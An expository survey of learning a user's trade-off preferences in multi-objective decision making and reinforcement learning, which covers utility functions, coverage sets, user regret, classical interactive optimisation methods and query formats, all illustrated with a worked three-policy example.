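# Learning a user's preferences while learning policies for several objectives

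## What does it mean to learn a user's preferences over several objectives?

Multi-objective decision making is the study of choices that serve several goals at once. The operator of a water reservoir, for example, wants to generate electricity, supply farmers downstream and keep the risk of flooding low, and no schedule of water releases is best for all three. The right schedule depends on how much of one goal the user (the "decision maker" in much of the literature) would give up for another. Preference elicitation means finding out this trade-off by asking the user questions. Decision analysts have done this in interviews since long before machine learning researchers took it up. Researchers now also build it into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act by trial and error.

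### Policies, value vectors and utility

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward after every step. Ordinarily the reward is a single number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a multi-objective version, in which the reward is a vector with one entry for each of two or more objectives. For the reservoir, the state would include the water level, the action would be the amount to release, and the reward vector could hold the electricity generated, the irrigation shortfall and the flood damage. The last two would be counted as negative numbers so that a higher number is always better.

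A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value vector is the return it can expect on each objective:

V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the reward vectors at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With one objective, V is a number, so any two policies can be compared by their values. If there are two objectives, one policy can have a higher value on the first and a lower value on the second, and then the values alone are not enough to determine which policy is better.

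A utility function u turns a policy's value vector V into one number that measures how much the user likes the policy. The minimal assumption is that u increases in every objective, so a gain on one objective with no loss on the others is always an improvement. Most work also assumes that u is linear, with u(V) = w·V, where the weights in w are positive and add up to 1. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the linear form as still ubiquitous and points out that it cannot enforce a strict priority of one objective over another. In all these cases, u applies to expected returns, so the user judges a policy by its average over many runs rather than by each run.

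### Three policies and one user

Suppose a system has two objectives and can follow policy A, B or C. The first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w.

| Policy | Value vector | Utility | Best when | Utility at w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | w > 0.6 | 5.5 |
| B | (6, 6) | 6 | 0.4 < w < 0.6 | 6.0 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10(1 − w) | w < 0.4 | 4.5 |

A beats B when 10w > 6, which means w is above 0.6. C beats B when 10(1 − w) > 6, which means w is below 0.4. B is best when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The user's true weight is 0.55, so B is the right choice, but the system does not know this weight.

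This user cares somewhat more about the first objective but still does not want the policy that maximises it. The choice also responds unevenly to the weight. Moving w from 0.41 to 0.59 leaves the choice at (6, 6), but moving it from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the choice to (10, 0). Hayes and colleagues make this point against engineers who tune weights by hand until the behaviour looks acceptable. Doubling the reward for power output, they argue, will not in general double the power output. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical coupling that should engage both quickly and smoothly. In the earlier study, the researchers combined both aims in a single reward and got acceptable results. In the later one, the researchers tried several utility functions and found some better policies.

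### Which policies are worth keeping

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B would dominate a policy worth (5, 5), so no user with an increasing utility function would choose that policy. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, and it includes A, B and C.

A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function considered possible. Its required size depends on those functions. A fourth policy worth (4, 7) in the example would belong to the Pareto front, since no other policy dominates it. But no weight makes it the best, because its utility is 7 − 3w, which beats B only when w is below 1/3 and beats C only when w is above 3/7. {A, B, C} is therefore still a coverage set for users with linear utility. However, a user who requires at least 7 on the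 second objective, and then wants as much as possible of the first, would pick the fourth policy.

A system can also choose between policies at random. If it follows B with probability 0.7 and C otherwise, it gets (4.2, 7.2) on average, which dominates (4, 7). Hayes and colleagues use a general result of this kind to argue that, where random mixtures are allowed, mixing policies that are best for linear utilities is enough to build a best policy for any increasing utility function. Mixtures are not always acceptable, however. For example, patients would probably object to a doctor who chose their medicine at random.

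Knowledge about the user shrinks the coverage set, which is a main reason to elicit preferences early. If the system learns only that w is above 0.5, it can discard C.

### The bandit version

A simpler setting, the multi-objective bandit, has no states. Each action, called an arm, returns a random reward vector from a fixed distribution, and the system can estimate the arm's mean vector μ only by pulling it repeatedly. If B were an arm, one pull might return (8, 3) and the next (5, 9), but the average over many pulls would approach (6, 6). The definitions of utility, dominance and coverage carry over unchanged, with an arm's mean vector in place of a policy's value vector. *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*, by Drugan and Nowe, is an early treatment of this setting.

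### Stating, choosing or answering questions

Preferences can enter the learning process in three ways. One is for the user to state them beforehand. Given w = 0.55, the system reduces the reward vector to one number, solves an ordinary single-objective problem and learns only B.

Alternatively, the system can first learn a whole coverage set, and the user then chooses from it. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, call this the decision support scenario and complain that researchers have focused on producing the set and done little to help users choose from it. A user can easily look over three policies, but a coverage set can be infinite, and choosing from it then requires a method, often one that asks the user questions.

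The third way is to ask the user questions during learning. For example, the system asks whether the user would rather have (10, 0) or (6, 6). The answer "(6, 6)" implies w < 0.6, so the system can stop working on A, and one more question determines whether the user prefers B or C. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach because learning every trade-off takes a lot of computation and the user will want only one of them. Experiments are needed to determine whether asking questions during learning works better than asking them before or after.

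### Why not just ask for the weights?

If users could state how much weight they give each objective, there would be little left to study. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who tells a navigation system that scenery gets a 3, traffic a 2 and road surface a 1. People don't talk this way, but unfamiliarity is not the only reason stating weights is hard.

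A weight on an objective has meaning only relative to a scale. "Safety matters twice as much as speed" is incomplete without saying how much safety is being compared with how much speed. Decision analysts usually score each objective from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best, so the weight is the value of going from worst to best. If rents run from 600 to 1,500 euros, the weight on rent is the value of saving 900 euros. If they run from 1,000 to 1,100, it is the value of saving 100 and should be much smaller. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, ran two experiments to test whether people's weights change with the range. Importance weights that people stated directly did not. Weights derived indirectly, from judgments of swings from worst to best or from trade-offs between attributes, did change, but less than the theory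 requires.

Another part is precision. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. For the user with w = 0.55, making up for the loss of one unit of the first objective takes 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, units of the second. At w = 0.6, where the best policy changes, it takes 1.5 units. Few people are likely to be able to tell by introspection that their own figure is 1.22 and not 1.5, and Keeney lists 12 mistakes that people frequently make in setting such figures.

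The weights also depend on how the questions are asked. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, had 336 people weigh rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops for a hypothetical apartment. Participants adjusted one attribute until two apartments seemed equally good, and the researchers calculated weights from the answers. Each person answered two sets of questions, one built around the attribute they had ranked most important and the other around the one they had ranked least important. Consistent answers would have given identical weights, but the top attribute averaged 0.592 with the first set and 0.553 with the second, while the middle attribute rose from 0.272 to 0.331. Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which people start adjusting from the worst level and stop too soon. A shift of 0.059,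 as in the middle attribute, would move the user in the example from 0.55 to above 0.6, and so from B to A.

In a user study reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants who tuned reward weights by hand for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, also ended up with widely different numbers. This is weaker evidence because multiplying every weight by the same positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so different numbers can express the same preference.

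Zintgraf and colleagues judge that people can more easily say they prefer film A to film B than that they like a film "0.4 much", and that such comparisons are more stable over time. However, behavioural research cited by Sun and colleagues suggests that people often construct their preferences while answering rather than recalling existing ones. If so, a fixed true weight such as 0.55 is an idealisation, although nearly all the mathematics in the field relies on it.

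### Learning the objectives and learning the trade-off

The learner may not know how much reward each option yields on each objective or how the user trades the objectives off, and these two unknowns are easy to confuse. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot that has smashed a vase. The robot could have swerved, but it estimated that this would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. If the owner thinks the estimate is too high, they are disputing the value on one objective. If they accept the estimate but think saving the vase was worth the extra risk to the dog, they are disputing the utility function.

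Either kind of error can lead to the same bad choice. Suppose the system has the correct weight, w = 0.55, but overestimates A as (12, 0). It then calculates a utility of 6.6 for A and prefers A to B. If it instead has all the correct values but estimates w as 0.65, it calculates a utility of 6.5 for A and again prefers it. More trials of A would correct the overestimate but not the weight, which requires asking the user another question.

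Studies differ in what the system has to learn. Shao and colleagues assume the decision process is fully known, so the system only has to learn the user's weights. Other work collects separate human feedback for each objective, for example by asking which of two chatbot answers is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. This teaches the system what each objective rewards, but not how much helpfulness a given user would give up for harmlessness. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes another variant, in which the researchers give a human judge a set of weights and ask which of two behaviours is better under them. Because the researchers set the weights, the answers don't show what trade-off the judge personally wants.

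Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose the objectives before weighting them. Their process derives measurable outcomes from a description of the task, selects some of these as reward terms, and then fits the weights by asking for preferences. The last step is preference elicitation in the sense used here, because the objectives are already named and the remaining task is to learn how much of one the user would give up for more of another.

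Sometimes neither the policies' outcomes nor the user's preferences are known in advance. *IMO3* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) considers a designer who knows neither what candidate policies would achieve nor how to put the desired trade-off into numbers. It estimates the outcomes from logged data and the trade-off from the designer's answers. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) studies a bandit with both unknowns and assumes that they are independent. This is reasonable in its hotel example, because a traveller's tastes do not alter a hotel's price or location. The two can still be hard to learn separately. If a system saw only an overall satisfaction of 6, the arm could be worth (6, 6) under any weight, or (10, 0) with a weight of 0.6 on the first objective. The system in Cao and colleagues' study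 also sees the reward vector, which removes this ambiguity, but without another source of information it learns about the user only from the arms it pulls.

### User regret

User regret is the utility lost by using the chosen policy or arm instead of the one the user would like best. For a single final choice π, with π* the user's best policy, it is

u(V^π*) − u(V^π).

In the example, the user's regret is 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5 if the system picks A and 1.5 if it picks C. An error in the weight matters only if it changes the choice. A system that estimates w = 0.45 is off by 0.10 but still picks B, with no regret, whereas one that estimates w = 0.61 is off by only 0.06 but picks A.

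This measure suits cases where the options tried during learning don't affect anyone. Wang and colleagues use it because their designer deploys one policy after a fixed number of questions. Reymond and colleagues count only the arm that the system recommends after using up its budget of pulls and questions.

Sometimes the trying-out has consequences of its own. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, give the example of ambulances that are already on the road while the system is still learning how to deploy them. They therefore add up the loss over all T rounds and take the expectation, which gives the cumulative user regret

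E[Σₜ (u(μ*) − u(μ_a(t)))],

where a(t) is the arm pulled in round t and μ* is the mean vector of the user's best arm. A system that pulls A ten times, C ten times and B eighty times has a cumulative regret of 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 20. If it then recommends B, its regret on the final choice is zero.

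## What did earlier interactive decision methods ask of people, and what carries over to reinforcement learning?

Researchers in multiple-criteria decision making, a branch of operations research, began asking users questions during the search in the early 1970s. They developed the idea for planning problems that a mathematical solver can optimise once someone supplies numbers for the trade-off. *Unified interactive multiple objective programming* (Gardiner and Steuer, 1994) showed that nearly all of these interactive methods run the same loop. The system sets some parameters, solves one or more optimisation problems, shows the user the resulting value vectors, and resets the parameters according to the user's reaction. The methods differ mainly in what the user has to supply, which ranges from exact trade-off rates to a yes or no.

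The policies A (10, 0), B (6, 6) and C (0, 10) can represent such a planning problem if the system can also mix them at random. For example, using A half the time and B half the time gives an average of (8, 3).

### Trade-off rates and concessions

*An Interactive Approach for Multi-Criterion Optimization* (Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg, 1972) illustrates its method with the running of an academic department. In Gardiner and Steuer's account of a round, the user starts from an attainable value vector and states weights that hold at that point. A user at C, who has plenty of the second objective and none of the first, might give 0.8 and 0.2. The system maximises the weighted sum, which leads to A. Because these weights may be right only near C, the system shows the user evenly spaced points on the line from C to A, such as (2.5, 7.5), (5, 5) and (7.5, 2.5), and the user picks one. At (5, 5)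 the user might state equal weights, and the next line runs from there to B.

This works for a user whose trade-off changes from place to place, but in every round the user must supply the kind of number that people find hard to give. *A Time-Sharing Computer Program for the Solution of the Multiple Criteria Problem* describes software for an algorithm by Geoffrion that has the user make a series of simple comparisons instead.

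STEM, which Benayoun and colleagues published in 1971, asks the user for concessions. The system maximises each objective separately to find the ideal point, here (10, 10), which no policy reaches. It then looks for the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights this is B, at (6, 6), which is 4 short on both objectives. The user says which objective may get worse and by how much. If the second may fall by 3, the system requires at least 6 on the first objective and 3 on the second, then solves again with all the weight on the first, which gives (8, 3). The method stops when the user won't give up anything more.

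A concession is easy to state, but it shows what the user would accept, which may not be what they would prefer. The user with w = 0.55 values (8, 3) at 5.75 and B at 6, so this round has made the outcome worse for them.

### Judgments that cut the weight space

Zionts and Wallenius (1976) reduced the questions to yes or no. In *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, they assume that the user has a linear or, more generally, concave utility function but cannot write it down, and they prove that their method converges.

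Kaliszewski and Zionts (2004), in *A generalization of the Zionts-Wallenius multiple criteria decision making algorithm*, describe how a round works. The system chooses weights, finds the best policy for them and asks the user to compare it with its neighbours, the adjacent corner points of the attainable set. Suppose the system begins with w = 0.7. The utilities of A, B and C are then 7, 6 and 3, so A is the trial policy, and its only neighbour on the front is B. The user's true weight is 0.55, so they prefer B. If their utility function is linear, this preference implies that w < 0.6.

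The system now picks a weight from the remaining interval, say 0.3. The best policy at that weight is C, with a utility of 7. The user again prefers the neighbouring policy B, so w > 0.4. B is the best policy for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and the user has already preferred it to both its neighbours, so the search ends.

When two policies are too similar to compare, the system describes the change from one to the other. For example, moving from A to B loses 4 of the first objective and gains 6 of the second. If the user likes this exchange, then −4w + 6(1 − w) > 0, which again gives w < 0.6. Kaliszewski and Zionts report that such questions mattered little in practice, because the original algorithm visits only corner points. Their extension covers curved sets, which have no adjacent corners. In this extension, the user can also limit the exchange rate between two objectives, which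 the system converts into a limit on the ratio of their weights.

The cuts depend on the utility function being linear, or close to it. The fourth policy from the earlier example, D, is worth (4, 7). The user who requires at least 7 on the second objective prefers D to both B and C, but no weight is consistent with both answers. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* attributes this inconsistency to fitting linear constraints to a nonlinear utility function. The system then has to drop some of the constraints, which means discarding some of the user's answers.

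Steuer and Choo (1983) also shrink a space of weights, but their weights multiply shortfalls from an ideal point, as in STEM, rather than the objectives themselves. The method is named after the mathematician Chebyshev, spelled Tchebycheff, because it judges a policy by its largest weighted shortfall. Gardiner and Steuer explain that to show the user P policies, the system typically draws 2P well-spaced weight vectors, solves a problem for each and keeps the P results that differ most. The user picks a favourite. The system then calculates the weights that make this policy's weighted shortfalls equal, and draws its next sample from a smaller region around them. Measured from (11, 11), a point slightly above the ideal, B falls short by 5 on both objectives, so the next region centres on equal weights. Picking a favourite is easy, and the user's utility needn't be linear, but the method requires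 a lot of computation, since a round with seven options takes 14 solver calls.

### Reference points and the achievement function

The user can also name the level they would like on each objective. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, concluded that any such reference point can replace weights, whether or not it is attainable. However, choosing the policy nearest to the reference point fails when the user asks for too little. If the user asks for (4, 4), a policy worth (5, 5) is nearer to that point than B is, even though B is better on both objectives.

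Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, replaces distance with an achievement function, which keeps rising after a policy has passed the reference point. For a value vector V and a reference point r, its simplest form is

σ(V, r) = minᵢ (Vᵢ − rᵢ) + ε Σᵢ (Vᵢ − rᵢ),

where ε is a small positive number. The first term looks only at the objective that does worst relative to the user's wish. With r = (4, 4) and ε = 0.01, the policy worth (5, 5) scores 1.02 and B scores 2.04.

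Now suppose the user asks for (5, 8), which is out of reach, and that random mixing is unacceptable.

| Policy | Value vector | Difference from (5, 8) | Achievement, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (5, −8) | −8.03 |
| B | (6, 6) | (1, −2) | −2.01 |
| C | (0, 10) | (−5, 2) | −5.03 |
| D | (4, 7) | (−1, −1) | −1.02 |

The system picks D, which no weighted sum would select. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and D lies just below the line from B to C, so any such line through D has either B or C on its better side. Points with equal achievement lie along two edges that meet in a corner. When the corner is at D, the better side contains little more than the points that beat D on both objectives, and it includes neither B nor C.

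The second term of the function breaks ties. Without it, (4, 7) would score the same as (4, 9). The term also slightly widens the corner of the function's contours, which rules out policies where a tiny sacrifice on one objective would bring a huge gain on another. Wierzbicki proves that, once the objectives are on comparable scales, the function can reach every policy whose trade-offs stay below 1 + 1/ε, which is 101 for ε = 0.01.

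This approach does not estimate the user's utility. Wierzbicki argues that a program should not try to outguess its user, and compares a good program to a perfect staff. The staff accepts the manager's targets without argument, gets as close to them as possible, and keeps improving the result if they are too easy. The manager then looks at the result and sets new targets.

### Sorting objectives and starting from the bottom

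In NIMBUS, a method by Miettinen and Mäkelä, the user looks at a current solution and sorts the objectives into five classes: improve, improve up to a stated level, keep, allow to get worse, and change freely (Ceyhan, 2026, *ParetoChat*). At B, the user might ask for the first objective to rise to 8 and allow the second to fall to 3. More than one optimisation problem can fit the same classification, and their solutions may differ, so *Synchronous approach in interactive multiobjective optimization* (2006) proposes solving several at once. According to the NIMBUS online help, one classification can produce up to four new solutions.

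On the Pareto front, improving one objective means giving up some of another. Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues (2010), in *NAUTILUS method*, argue that people react differently to gains and losses, and that what they have already seen affects what they hope for. A NAUTILUS session therefore starts from the nadir point, which combines the worst values found on the front. In the example this is (0, 0). The user says which improvements matter most, and the system moves part of the way to the front, perhaps to (3, 3). Each new point is better than the last, and according to the documentation of DESDEO's *Nautilus*, an open implementation, only the final one is Pareto optimal.

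Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, describe this as a move towards interaction free of trade-offs. The user still makes trade-offs, but they are less visible. Either objective could reach 10 from (0, 0), but only 8 from (3, 3), because the system doesn't let the other fall below 3. A and C can therefore no longer be reached.

### Steering a population with a preference model

Evolutionary algorithms recombine and alter a population of candidate solutions to create new ones, then keep the better ones. With several objectives, "better" usually means Pareto dominance, which becomes less useful for ranking candidates as the number of objectives grows, because hardly any candidate dominates another. A model of the user's preferences can rank them instead. In interactive versions, the algorithm pauses periodically for the user to compare some candidates, then refits the model and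 uses it to decide which candidates to keep.

*Interactive Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via Learning-to-Rank* (Li, Lai and Yao, 2022) traces how these models developed. Phelps and Köksalan, who pioneered the approach, fitted a weighted sum to pairwise comparisons by linear programming. Battiti and Passerini replaced the weighted sum with a polynomial, fitted with a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes. In the NEMO methods, Branke and colleagues fitted utility functions that add up a separate increasing function for each objective. The fitted function replaces the rule that would otherwise keep the population evenly spread. Li and colleagues trained a neural network to rank solutions, within a framework designed to steer any evolutionary algorithm. They tested it on 48 benchmark problems with up to 10 objectives.

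More flexible models can fit more kinds of user, but it is harder to see what they have learned. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (October 2026), Quadt, Čule and colleagues proposed a decision tree that a user can read. The tree splits the space of value vectors at thresholds and gives each region an estimated utility with an uncertainty. To choose a threshold, the system counts the comparisons in which the winner is above it and the loser below, subtracts the number with the reverse pattern, and divides the absolute difference by the number of comparisons.

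Suppose the user with w = 0.55 has preferred B to A, B to C and A to C. A threshold of 8 on the first objective separates A from the others. A lost to B and beat C, so this threshold scores 0. A threshold of 3 separates C, which lost both its comparisons, so it scores 2/3 and the system splits there. Only the comparison of B with A remains, and a second split at 8 separates them. The tree now represents this user as preferring solutions between 3 and 8 on the first objective.

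The tree also helps to choose the next question. The query selection rule favours pairs likely to contain a very good option, and adds a bonus for pairs that would help to divide the best region further. Choosing questions this actively is unusual. Quadt and colleagues tabulate 21 algorithms and mark only three as using active learning to choose questions, though their text names only two of these. Eight choose at random. The table is not a full survey, but it suggests that researchers have put more work into fitting answers than into choosing questions. A badly chosen question can waste the user's time. For example, once the system knows that w < 0.6, a user with linear utility who is asked to choose between B and (8, 3) can only answer B.

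Quadt and colleagues tested the method with 50 simulated users for each problem, who answered four rounds of questions. With five objectives, which meant 20 questions, the best solution in the final population was typically 22% worse than the best one found by the same kind of evolutionary algorithm without preference information. For two other interactive methods, it was 109% and 184% worse. All three methods were therefore more likely to miss the user's favourite solution than a search without preference information, though that search leaves the user to find the favourite among 128 solutions. Using preferences did improve the average solution, by 34% for the new method and by 53% and 43% for the other two, which narrowed their search more aggressively.

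A readable tree still needs careful interpretation. In a car design problem with a simulated user, the tree's best region required a vehicle weight of at least 1,676 kg, although the user wanted light cars. Heavier cars among the available designs had better crash protection. The rule describes where the good compromises are, but someone could easily mistake it for a preference for heavy cars.

### When every solution has to be learned

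In the classical setting, a solver call returns a new solution and its exact values. The same can hold for a Markov decision process if the system knows all the probabilities and rewards. A system that learns by trial and error may need a training run for each new policy, and it can only estimate the policy's values from a limited number of episodes. The 14 solver calls of a Tchebycheff round could become 14 training runs. Evolutionary search is even more demanding. On the two-objective problems, Quadt and colleagues evolved a population of 32 for 1,000 generations before asking the first question, or about 32,000 evaluations. Each evaluation is a quick calculation on a benchmark, but evaluating a policy can take many episodes.

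Cutting the weight space carries over well to reinforcement learning, because a cut describes the user's preferences and not the policies. If a user prefers B's (6, 6) to A's (10, 0), then under linear utility w < 0.6, even if (10, 0) was a poor estimate of A. But it may be wrong to conclude that A is useless. If further training brings A to (11, 0), A beats B whenever w is above 6/11, or about 0.545, so a user with w = 0.55 would value A at 6.05 and B at 6. A learning system can therefore keep its cuts but should discard policies only provisionally, with a margin for error in their values.

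The stopping rule of Zionts and Wallenius needs more changes before it can be used in reinforcement learning. It relies on a solver that can list every neighbour of the current solution, whereas a learner has only the policies it has found. The convergence proof does not cover the case where training has missed a policy. For example, if training has missed a policy worth (8, 5), which this user would value at 6.65, no number of answers in favour of B will reveal it.

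Weighted sums fit reinforcement learning easily because the system can apply the weights to the reward at each step, add up the results and use any single-objective algorithm. The achievement function and the largest-shortfall measure can't be applied step by step in this way. Suppose a policy earns (4, 0) in one step and (0, 4) in the next, with no discounting. Its total is (4, 4), so the smaller entry is 4, but taking the smaller entry at each step and adding gives 0. More generally, Hayes and colleagues note that nonlinear utility breaks the additivity on which many reinforcement learning methods depend. The system can still use a user's reference point to choose among policies it has already trained, but training a policy directly towards that point takes a different algorithm.

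Steering the search matters more when solutions take more computation, since each answer can prevent training that wouldn't benefit the user. But it can also narrow the search too early, a risk that Quadt and colleagues measured. Their algorithm keeps an archive, twice the size of the population, of solutions from the whole front so that it can recover if the user's preferences shift. A reinforcement learning system can do the same with trained policies. Storing a policy takes few resources compared with training it again, and Hayes and colleagues point out that people change their minds.

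The most useful idea may be to have a learning phase before the decision phase. Wierzbicki advises users to postpone their choice while they explore what is possible, and regards inconsistent answers during this phase as valuable. Gardiner and Steuer let the user change methods along the way, for instance by using Tchebycheff samples to find a promising area and then reference points to settle on a final solution. Exploring becomes impractical if the user has to wait for a training run after every remark. *Pareto navigator for interactive nonlinear multiobjective optimization* (2009) presents a way to avoid this wait by first computing a fairly small set of solutions, then building an approximation of the front from them and letting the user explore it. Ojalehto (2014) makes such an approximation more accurate in the areas that interest the user.

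In reinforcement learning, the system could train policies A, B and C and let the user explore the lines between them. If the user stops at (8, 3), a random mixture of A and B achieves those values without further training. If random choice is unacceptable, the system has to train another policy and may not find one with those values. The user's feedback during exploration should guide what the system shows next, but it should not permanently rule out any weights, because the user is still finding out what they want.

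## What should the user be asked to compare?

Systems that estimate a utility function from a user's answers can ask for them in many forms. Suppose the user with w = 0.55 has linear utility, makes no mistakes and sees policies A (10, 0), B (6, 6) and C (0, 10).

| Format | This user's answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Score A out of 10 | 5.5 | w = 0.55 |
| Compare A with B | B | w < 0.6 |
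| Pick the best of three | B | 0.4 < w < 0.6 |
| Rank all three | B, A, C | 0.5 < w < 0.6 |
| Sort into good and bad | A and B good, C bad | w > 0.5 |
| Set a minimum | At least 5 on the first objective | Rules out C; the effect on w depends on how the system interprets it |
| Free text | "The first matters slightly more, but I won't give up the second entirely" | w > 0.5, and probably w < 0.6 |

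A score seems to be the most informative answer only if the system can treat it as exact. If a user rounds 5.5 up to 6, the system infers a weight of 0.6, which is where the best policy changes. A score for B would reveal nothing about the weight, because B is worth 6 at every weight.

### Scores and comparisons

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says comparisons are popular because people are assumed to find them easier than absolute scores. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, cite evidence that ratings can be cheaper and easier than comparisons. However, they use only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which take much less thought than deciding between a score of 5.5 and 6.

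Goldberger and Rudi study how to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants, with a limited number of human judgments. Comparisons are inefficient at the start because there are so many possible pairs (2,775 for 75 items), and many of them would match two poor items. A few ratings show which items are promising, and comparisons can then separate the close contenders. In simulations, an algorithm that combined ratings and comparisons beat the few existing methods for this problem. The algorithm has to avoid valuing ratings for showing how good the items are on average, which reduces uncertainty but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

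This argument for starting with ratings is weaker when the system has each policy's value vector. If a user prefers a poor policy worth (3, 0) to another worth (0, 3), then w > 0.5, which also helps to rank the good policies.

Users can also say how strongly they prefer one option, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that such graded comparisons have outperformed plain ones. Zintgraf and colleagues decided against using graded comparisons because people's preferences are ordinal by nature, and a model that treats degrees of preference as exact ratios could easily be wrong.

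### Pairs, rankings and groups

Zintgraf and colleagues compared four formats for choosing from a coverage set. Their system models the user's utility with a Gaussian process, which can fit curved utility functions. The process estimates the utility of every value vector and how uncertain each estimate is. After each answer, the system updates the model and selects the policy with the highest expected improvement on the best one so far. It selects only from the coverage set, since showing unattainable options could waste questions and raise false hopes.

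Each query adds one new policy. In the pairwise format, the user compares it with the winner of the previous query. In the ranking format, the user inserts it into an ordered list of all policies seen so far. In the clustering format, the user picks a single best policy and sorts the others into groups. In the "top-rank" format, the user orders the top three and puts the rest in one group. The pairwise format can miss useful comparisons. If B beats A and then C, the system never learns how A compares with C, and in the table that judgment raises the lower limit on w from 0.4 to 0.5.

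The researchers also used the fact that more of each objective is better. They started the model from a linear utility with equal weights, and added comparisons, not shown to the user, that ranked every selected policy above the nadir point and below the ideal point. Both helped in simulation. Keeping the linear starting point eventually made results worse, so the best version dropped it after five queries.

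The experiments comparing the formats used simulated users with random nonlinear utility functions over five objectives, with 100 runs for each setting. Utility ranged from 0 to 1, and the noise in the users' judgments had a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. Pairwise queries did worst at both noise levels, taking longer to find good policies and levelling off at a lower utility. Ranking was generally best, but with the higher noise its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant. The experiments measured performance by the number of queries rather than the user's effort, which differs between formats. Inserting a tenth policy into a ranked list of nine can take three or four comparisons, whereas a pairwise query takes one.

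The advantage that ranking had in the simulations did not clearly appear in the study with people. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, compared job offers that differed in salary, days working from home and length of probation. They answered on behalf of a described persona so that the researchers could calculate how good each offer was. They had one minute each for pairwise, ranking and clustering queries. In that minute they answered about 15 pairwise queries, or 8 to 10 of the other kinds, and reached similar utility with all three.

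Participants nevertheless liked ranking most and clustering least. They were slightly more likely to find ranking too much effort, and they felt best understood in the pairwise format. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ranking gives people more control and lets them see earlier options. The researchers had expected clustering to be the easiest and most popular format and could not explain why it wasn't.

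Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then tried pairwise and ranking queries. A simulator had produced results for 256 traffic-control settings in a busy area at rush hour, measured on 11 objectives such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Removing the dominated settings left 75.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Format used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22, in 4:06 minutes | 20, in 2:37 minutes |
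| Ranking queries | 8, in 1:43 minutes | 12, in 6:14 minutes |
| Preferred format | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts took longer with whichever format they used first, so their times are weak evidence about which format is faster. The two experts reached the same setting by ranking and different settings by pairwise comparison. This might mean that ranking is more reliable, but the evidence is weak because there were only two experts and no measure of their true utility. Across the whole study, ranking performed better in simulation and was more popular than pairwise comparison, but people did not make better choices with it.

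*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later survey, also describes rankings as more informative than pairwise comparisons but more of a burden. A ranking of four options implies six pairwise preferences, while picking the best of four implies three. Ranking also creates more opportunities for error. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best option, then the best of those remaining, until all are ranked. The probability of each choice is proportional to the exponential of the option's utility. With utilities of 6, 5.5 and 4.5, the user picks the best option, B, first with probability 0.55, but produces the whole correct ranking with probability 0.40.

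Since Zintgraf's study, grouping has done better with a different interface. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) show users a map of a robot's behaviours, which software has clustered by similarity. Users pick two groups of videos, edit them if they like, and say which group is closer to what they want. In simulations on six robotics tasks, this raised the return of the final policy by 69.34% compared with pairwise queries. Expert users gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time, though this is less impressive than it sounds because one judgment about two groups yields many preferences. Getting more preferences from each judgment is still useful, because Kompatscher and colleagues report that teaching a simulated robot something as simple as walking forward requires more than 700 pairwise comparisons.

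### Value vectors, trajectories or whole policies

None of these formats specifies what an option looks like to the user. A value vector is compact and contains everything that matters under the usual model of utility. But the user has to understand the units, and in the Amsterdam study each option had 11 of them. A value vector also doesn't show how much the outcome varies from one run to the next.

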